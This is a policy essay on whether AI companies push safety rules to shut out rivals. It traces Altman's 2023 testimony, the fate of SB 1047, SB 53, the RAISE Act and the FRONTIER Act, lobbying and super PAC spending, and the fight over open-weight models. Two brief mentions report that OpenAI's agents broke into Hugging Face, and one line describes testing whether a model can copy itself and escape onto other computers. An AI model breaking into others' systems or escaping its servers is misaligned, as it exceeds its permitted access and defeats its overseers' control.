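On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, quotes Senator Dick Durbin as saying he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Altman gave his fullest answer when Senator John Kennedy asked what rules each witness would make as king or queen for a day. He said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. The agency would test models before release, for example to see whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would also check whether the model met the standards.

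Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do at the time. He offered Senator Jon Ossoff two ways to decide which models would need one. The easier way was to set a threshold of computing power, which the agency could raise or lower as algorithms improved. He preferred to define dangerous abilities, and when Ossoff pressed him he named two: persuading or manipulating people, and helping to create novel biological agents.

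He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He warned that an agency could impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects would work under a lighter framework, though he did not promise them complete freedom, because a smaller model could still cause great harm.

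Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for regulating AI internationally. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but he thought the United States had enough power over AI companies and the chip supply to set standards that other countries would have to work with.

The large companies were not asking for the same thing. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be an agency, IBM's Montgomery answered, "I don't think so." IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and thought existing regulators could enforce many of them. Montgomery later softened her position, agreeing with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

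Altman also passed up an obvious chance to frighten the senators. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and did not elaborate.

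### Three more documents in May

On 22 May Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described the international body in more detail in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which concerns systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The body would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. It would focus on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies could begin adopting such measures voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The post also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much their systems improve each year.

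Systems below the threshold would not need licences or audits, which the post calls "burdensome mechanisms". It says the risks of existing systems are comparable to those of other internet technologies. The threshold would have exempted small developers, but also GPT-4 and everything else OpenAI was selling.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published its own plan three days later. Its president, Brad Smith, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Anyone applying Yandle's theory would examine the second licence closely, because Microsoft already owned one of the world's largest networks of data centres. A newcomer would have had to build a data centre that met the licensing standard or rent one from a company like Microsoft.

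The extinction statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, followed on 30 May. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Hassabis among the signers. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counts more than 350 signers, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. According to CIO Dive, nobody had signed from Amazon or from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a forum for effective altruists, notes that Meta's executives had not signed either.

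The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls only for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. It mentions no licence, agency or threshold, so a person could sign it and oppose every proposal Altman had made to the Senate. The organisers said they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the danger seriously. Altman signed it two weeks after the hearing, which is a fair reason to connect the warning with his call for licensing, but his signature is not evidence of what the other signers wanted.

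### The proposal and the accusation

Andreessen predicted a cartel of government-approved vendors, and LeCun accused Altman and others of trying to capture their regulators. Altman's testimony contradicts any charge that he wanted every start-up to need a licence. He also didn't ask for a grandfather clause, the sort of detail Yandle would look for.

But the critics had a stronger case than that version of the charge suggests. Persuasion was the first ability Altman named as a threshold, and Marcus had already told the senators about research in which opinionated language models changed users' views. Read literally, that threshold could have covered fairly modest chatbots in 2023, including open-source ones. If the agency lowered its limit on computing power, the licence might also have applied to more developers over time. A start-up would be exempt only until it was ready to challenge OpenAI,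 when it would need the agency's permission.

Altman's other answers were not reassuring either. Asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to build the most advanced models, he saw both "benefits and danger", the benefit being that regulators would have fewer companies to watch. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send recommendations. An agency led by people he recommended would have started out uncomfortably close to OpenAI, a company it had to license.

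Participants in the Senate hearing raised the risk of capture independently of Andreessen. Marcus warned that regulation could become so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by those they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal worried that rules could help large firms grow and exclude competition.

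Whether the licence would have protected OpenAI depended on the threshold, the cost of compliance and the people running the agency, none of which Altman specified. His outline could have become either a narrow safety law or a barrier to competitors. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the proposal was at most an attempt at capture, because it did not change policy.

### Six hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how industry influenced the senators' thinking. It covers all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes to find the ideas about AI that participants shared.

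Leach finds that industry witnesses kept arguing that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies need freedom to innovate so that American values prevail over China's. Senators repeated these ideas, often without the original caveats. For example, Altman had said that existing systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

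Catastrophe is not among these themes. If the companies had relied mainly on fear to influence Congress, one would expect it to feature prominently. But Leach looked for ideas that drew on familiar visions of progress or on industry's account of the public interest, so the method could easily miss warnings. The study also gives examples instead of counting how often each group used a theme. Its figures for industry's presence are inconsistent, since industry representatives make up "ten of sixteen participants" in the text, while the appendix lists 21 people and classifies eight as solely in the technology industry.

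Leach criticizes Altman's plea to leave small companies and open-source developers alone as an appeal to the American dream that helps justify unfettered development. Libertarians accuse Altman of the opposite, wanting to shut small developers out. Leach also concludes that Altman was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI down. Altman did reject the pause, but a licence that an agency can refuse or withdraw would slow a developer down, and so would the yearly limit in OpenAI's post.

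### Brussels

OpenAI asked for less regulation in Europe, where a binding law was much closer. TIME reported in June 2023, citing documents obtained from the European Commission, that the company had lobbied officials in 2022 over the draft AI Act. Some proposals would have made it easier to class general-purpose systems as high-risk, a category that carried strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

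The text that the European Parliament approved that June did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and TIME found that it included several changes OpenAI had proposed. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also classifies systems as high-risk mainly by how they are used. It places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, but it doesn't require a licence to train or release them. These outcomes can't be attributed to OpenAI alone, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes.

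OpenAI's position in Brussels was consistent with its post of 22 May, in which it also argued for light treatment of existing systems. But the position was very convenient for the company, and it fits the complaint Bristow and colleagues record about firms that call for regulation but avoid it for "lesser" technologies.

### May 2025

Congress did not pass a licensing law. On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He appeared with Smith of Microsoft and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. All four urged a hands-off approach, as *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a heavy-handed system of prior approval, Altman said it would be disastrous.

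Fortune (2025) described Altman's testimony that year as "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. He said, "We just need to keep doing the things that have worked for so long." In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he called AGI "a weakly defined term", although he had earlier wanted licensing to begin as AGI approached.

In one respect the change was smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had never wanted licences for the systems that existed at the time. Its later *AI progress and recommendations* still calls for "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and open-source models, and treats superintelligence as a separate case. But the models of 2025 were much closer than GPT-4 to the abilities Altman had named as thresholds, so by his own argument the case for a licensing agency should have become stronger.

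The reversal is evidence against the view that OpenAI wanted licensing to protect it from rivals. It had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023, so a barrier to entry would have been more useful to it. Critics can reply that licensing had become politically unachievable, or that OpenAI now expected to gain more from having few rules. The second reply may be right, but it changes the accusation from seeking protective rules to weakening regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

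A rival explanation is that the 2023 request was cheap talk, the economists' term for a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit him to anything. Altman asked for licensing from a Congress that had failed to pass even a national privacy law. The licences would have applied to future systems, and there was no bill for him to support. The request earned him goodwill, and Blumenthal called the witnesses' willingness to take part "genuine and authentic". This explanation also accounts for what happened in Brussels, where strict rules would have burdened OpenAI, and in 2025, when the committee's chairman was hostile to such rules.

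Altman's call for an agency could have been sincere even if it committed him to little. He had asked for a similar agency in 2015, and Marcus, who trusted the companies very little, told the senators that Altman's fear was "very apparent" to someone sitting next to him. Altman may have believed in the agency but been unwilling to do much to get it. He may also have come to worry more about China. At the 2023 hearing he had already warned that regulation could slow American companies so much that China moved ahead, and by 2025 that worry seems to have outweighed his support for licensing.

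## What AI companies lobbied for after 2023 and whom the laws bind

When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he had no bill to support or oppose. Since 2024 legislators have written several, and companies have had to take positions on particular duties, fines and thresholds. If safety laws protect incumbents, the largest developers should be the strongest supporters of these bills.

### Positions on actual bills

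The first bill, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". Musk, the head of xAI, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Libertarian critics, by contrast, feared it would reach too many small developers.

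| Measure | In favour | Against or critical | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic; Meta, with reservations; OpenAI after the signing | OpenAI before the signing, in part | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic at the signing | Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president helps fund | Law |
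| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Code for general-purpose models, EU, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed the safety chapter only | Meta refused to sign | Voluntary, in use |

By a generous count, leading developers backed two of the three state bills before the final vote. Musk and Anthropic backed SB 1047, and Anthropic also backed SB 53. OpenAI had backed none of the three by that point. Before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI asked him to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead.

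The companies became friendlier to regulation in the second half of 2025. In a letter against overriding state laws, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as evidence that the leading companies think SB 53 is the right direction. But OpenAI made its statement after the bill became law. It welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and praised this route to a national rule more than anything the law requires.

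The bills had also become milder. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks before the bill existed. Yandle would look closely at a rule that requires what the incumbents already do. Their support for SB 53 therefore shows that they could accept a law that demanded little of them, which is much less than the capture claim needs. The European code is even weaker evidence, because the AI Act imposes duties on these developers whether they sign or not, and the code is mostly a convenient way to show compliance.

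### Who falls above the line

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 40% for one that takes in $5 million. Critics are right that a fixed cost is a heavier burden on small companies, but a law that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue costs the smaller one nothing.

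Most of the American bills on catastrophic risk have such a threshold. Some also base it on the number of operations, or individual calculations, a computer performs while training a model.

| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, and the RAISE Act as first passed | Developers that spend over $100 million on training | Write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent disasters |
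| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| HB 286, Utah (failed in 2026) | The same two lines | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, and protect children who use large chatbots |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier (proposed) | Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
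| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would impose duties in tiers, with each tier also carrying the duties of the tiers below. The heaviest duties would fall on the companies that critics accuse of wanting them.

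The law professor Salib (2025), who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, writes about SB 1047 and the RAISE Act in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He observes that very few start-ups have nine-figure computing budgets, and that those which do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. He adds that any fine or compliance cost hurts a small firm more than a large one, so the objection that the laws burden small firms would count against any law. That is true except of laws that exempt small firms, as these two do.

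Some challengers would still have to comply. A young company just above the FRONTIER Act's second threshold would have about $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the 36 months the bill counts, or about $17 million and $333 million a year. A $2 million cost would be 0.6% of its yearly AI spending, though 12% of its yearly revenue. A company that can raise a billion dollars from investors before it has much to sell will not fail because of an audit.

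Fines endanger such a start-up more than paperwork does. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, even in the lowest tier, where a start-up may have no revenue. Google could easily pay that for a month. A careful regulator would fine the start-up less, but there is no rule in the summary requiring it.

The bill could also hurt companies that build on someone else's model. It counts the operations of the original training run and any "substantial modification" together, and gives officials 180 days to set the criteria for such a modification. A broad definition could cover a small firm that adapts a very large open-weight model. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days, and every business that depends on the model would have to wait or switch to another.

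The number of developers a law covers can also change after it passes. Computing gets cheaper, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more developers every year. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds, but lowering them would take another act of Congress. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends new definitions each year and the legislature decides. The European Commission can change its own threshold, which at 10²⁵ operations is already a tenth of the American one. A start-up that is exempt today therefore has no guarantee of staying exempt, and people who fear capture are right to watch the thresholds more closely than the duties.

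Estimates of cost are of limited use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, calculates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate does not measure what a start-up pays to comply with state laws.

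A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system, which the AI Act requires for high-risk uses such as hiring software, would cost a single firm €193,000 to €330,000. That is 4% to 7% of annual revenue for a company with €5 million in revenue, and the Act exempts no company on the basis of revenue. If AI rules are driving small firms out of business, the cause is more likely to be rules on present harms, which apply to ordinary software companies, than laws about catastrophe.

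### Why a mild federal law can be attractive

A company may want a federal law because it would override state laws. Suppose three states pass different safety laws, each costing a developer $2 million a year, and Congress considers a milder one that would cost $3 million a year. If the federal law is added to the state laws, the developer's annual cost rises from $6 million to $9 million, and the developer will oppose it. If the federal law preempts the state laws, the cost falls to $3 million, and the developer will support it, though its view of safety may be the same in both cases.

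The political scientist Anton Leicht proposed such a bargain before the midterm elections, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. Opponents of regulation would accept a strong but narrow federal safety law, and in return safety advocates would give up a broader set of state laws. He thought both camps had reason to settle quickly because they would soon lose influence to voters worried about jobs and children. Salib had argued against preemption in June 2025. No state then had a law on catastrophic risk, so there were no conflicting state laws to resolve, and he thought Congress was unlikely to pass a federal law in place of the state laws it forbade.

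Congress and the White House first tried to preempt state AI laws without offering much federal safety law in return. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in March 2025, and in June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. After the Senate removed the ban, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, was "an unfixable bill", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

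A draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 came closer to a trade, combining federal duties with a three-year freeze on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Fiefia calling three years "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later with narrower preemption. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but would leave alone state rules that protect minors or govern how people use AI.

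The reaction to the FRONTIER Act doesn't look much like an industry campaign to keep out competitors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects praise for it from nine organisations, mostly policy and safety groups, none of which develops AI models. TechNet, an association of technology executives, agreed that the country needs a federal framework, but its praise, "a constructive starting point", was for the June draft, which had broader preemption.

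Two of the nine organisations, Fathom and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, promote independent checks on AI companies. Fathom had also backed SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have state-approved private bodies certify developers. Another bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors. The verification firms are therefore better candidates than the developers for the role of bootlegger in the FRONTIER Act, because the law would oblige some of the world's richest companies to become their customers. The bill's sponsors seem to have seen a related danger, since it requires a yearly report on whether the verifiers are still independent of the AI industry.

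On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a revised outline with "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. The developer in the example above would still save money if the three states accepted the federal standard, but could pay $9 million if each kept a stricter law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She may be able to do so because Democrats won both houses of Congress that month.

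A federal floor, which lets states add their own rules, is a good test of what companies want. Companies that mainly want to escape state laws will lose interest in it, while those that mainly want safer AI, or a barrier against start-ups, have little reason to mind. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the panel Keith describes that the aim is "a harmonized national approach" and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. He is probably right about the cost. But libertarians use the same argument against safety laws, and CCIA, which uses it to support a federal one, represents large companies.

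OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. It was already subject to SB 53, and New York's law was to take effect in January. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House had reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026) recounts that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal talks. A company might well prefer written rules to restrictions imposed and lifted this way. Genuine alarm is also a possible motive, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. We can't tell from the call alone which motive mattered most, but OpenAI's response to floor preemption would be some evidence.

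### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the American-led body would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. AI companies would fund it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-weight developers.

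Within a week the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's idea. This time the largest developers backed a proposal, as the capture claim predicts. Nadella had said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. He may have changed his mind, or he may have seen other advantages in a regulator that the industry pays for.

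FINRA is a private body that writes its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve them. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) notes that an AI version would need a law as well, partly because competitors who agree to release products more slowly risk prosecution as a cartel. A law would remove that risk, but it would also bring the country closer to the cartel that Andreessen warned about than anything in SB 53 does.

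David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, attacked the idea in August as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that companies would have to wait for their models to be tested while China pulled ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, he thought the word "self-regulatory" disguised a new government agency, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

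The two complaints are hard to reconcile. A queue that slows everyone would hurt OpenAI and Google, which release new models every few months, and they could not control an agency that really answered to the government. But Sacks could reply that the queue would hurt challengers more, because an incumbent can keep selling last year's model while a challenger with its first frontier model has nothing to sell until the test is over. He could also reply that an agency that starts out independent can be captured later, as Olney expected of the railway commission. The harm to a challenger would depend on how long the tests take and whether the agency has enough staff to run several at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reasonably concludes that such design choices will decide whether the regulator works.

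Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone. His objection has more weight here than Sacks's because Cohere is the kind of smaller competitor that capture would hurt. Progressives also have doubts. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role under public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but want a new expert agency that would also deal with competition and data. By late November Amodei had gone further than the FINRA plan, with a published outline that would let the government itself block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* judges it more detailed than what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft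 or xAI had proposed.

### Election money

A company's political spending may not match its stated positions, so the two are worth comparing. Older firms dominate ordinary lobbying. In 2024 Meta reported spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic.

The newer developers are more prominent in elections, where their money supports both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and it supports candidates who want a single national framework for AI. Its rival, Public First, favours tighter rules and received $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic has given millions more, including one gift of $20 million, to Public First Action,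 a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, whom one network supported and the other opposed in a Democratic primary in New York City. Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, lost in June.

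This fits poorly with the claim that OpenAI wants safety laws in order to keep out competitors. The company spoke well of the RAISE Act in December 2025, but in the following months donations from its president, Brockman, helped defeat the politician who wrote it. Brockman donates as a private person, and his donations don't commit OpenAI to a position. Still, if OpenAI's leaders had expected the law to protect the company from start-ups, it would be odd for one of them to fund a campaign against the man who wrote it. The spending fits corrosive capture much better.

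AI super PACs spent little after the primaries. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to Sledge's figures, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, and most of the network's candidates in close races lost. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, also spent more than $1 million on each of two races, and both candidates it targeted lost.

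These sums are small beside the $737 million that corporations of all kinds gave in the 2026 elections, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026). But a super PAC may have influence without spending its money. Leicht imagines one calling congressional offices, mentioning its $100 million, and listing safety organisations it would rather they didn't talk to, though he offers no evidence that anyone made such calls. If the threat worked, legislators would avoid the subject of catastrophic risk because it wasn't worth the trouble, and the campaign accounts wouldn't show it.

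### Quieter channels

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for a 2024 paper that treats capture as a possible obstacle to making AI safe. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were trying to bring them about, and how. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its management of information. Seven mentioned the prestige that makes officials defer to the companies, and seven mentioned the media.

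The outcomes these experts feared most were no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. The last is close to the progressive charge, since a government could attend to extinction and neglect discrimination. The first two would not shield incumbents from competitors. The seventeen interviews record what informed people suspect, but they can't show how often the companies succeed. Experts who have read about agenda-setting will also find it easy to name.

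One of these channels can be studied in written records, because American agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule. Firms could use those comments to swamp officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, checked its output against comments they had marked by hand, and compared different kinds of commenters while holding comment length equal.

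Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Companies were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work, but when they did, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

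That conclusion is fair, with the stress on "alone". Citations are a poor measure of inside knowledge. When OpenAI tells an agency how its own models behave, it may cite nothing because nobody outside the company has published on the matter, and such comments could be the most influential. Trade associations also cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave careful legal argument to the associations that represent them.

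## Whether safety is a pretext for restricting open-weight models

An audit or a reporting duty costs OpenAI and Anthropic money, but a restriction on open-weight models would fall almost entirely on their competitors. Both companies make most of their money by selling access to models that stay on their own servers. A model that anyone can download takes customers from them, and its developer can't recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Commercial and safety motives therefore support the same restriction, which makes them harder to tell apart here than for any other proposed rule.

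The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains how open weights bring prices down. Any firm with servers can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, and competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. A closed developer that spent $1 billion training a model and sold 500 trillion tokens before replacing it would have to charge $2 per million tokens, on top of its computing costs, to recover the cost of training. A host of an open-weight model has no training cost to recover.

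Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written (News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3*, 2026). Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview for its Glasswing partners was more than eight times as high. By mid-2026 Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). OpenRouter's users probably shop around more than most, so Chinese models' share of the whole market is likely smaller.

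### How far open models lag

In May 2026, CAISI, the AI testing centre of the American standards agency NIST, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about six months older. Kimi K3 seems to have come closer to the frontier. On GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, it scored 1,687, behind Claude Fable 5 (1,815) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1,748) but ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (1,600).

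Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, and this lag matters to both sides of the dispute. When a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before someone can download a model with the same ability. During those months, the closed company can also charge extra for something its customers can't get free.

### Two arguments about safety

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse it, notice that a customer keeps asking about pathogens, close the account, and repair the model if a safeguard fails. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded model. The user can retrain it until it stops refusing, nobody else sees the requests, and copies made before a flaw was found remain in use.

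People who don't sell models make this argument too. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz says open-weight frontier models are unsafe in a way that can't be fixed. He argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model regardless of what officials conclude about it.

The argument for open weights is also partly about safety. In an open letter of July 2026, which IT-Online prints in full, Nvidia and its co-signers admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them. But they argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, a single failure affects everyone. This worry was not just theoretical, since OpenAI's agents had broken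 into Hugging Face that same month.

Customers also want independence from their supplier. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June 2026, customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks. A business running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working without interruption.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where public code lets many people find and repair flaws. The comparison holds for research but is weaker for misuse, because the owner of a vulnerable web server wants to install the repair, while someone who has downloaded a model to attack that server does not want to install a better safeguard. Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably also depends on the field, since a software company can issue a patch within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute.

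### The first federal decisions

In October 2023, the month LeCun accused the closed laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, President Biden issued an executive order asking the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

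The department's next rule, in January 2025, favoured open models. It controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so a strong open release would have freed weaker closed models from control. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and later rescinded it.

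### July 2026

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Most of the quarrel took place between those dates, before outsiders could download the model.

Dean Ball, who advised the White House for much of 2025, joined OpenAI in June to lead a team called Strategic Futures (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes his 17 July post about K3. Ball found the model about as good at coding as the best public models of early 2026 and did not think distillation could explain that. He was surprised that China allowed the release, "given potential risks", although he might accept open weights at that level of risk.

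News Anyway reports that Ball warned of "AI communism" and complained that open-weight models deter investment in AI infrastructure. He suggested that the administration's best move would be to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. For example, the Federal Reserve might say in a bulletin that such models could contain backdoors, and banks would then avoid them. He later said that this was a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open source until AI becomes too dangerous.

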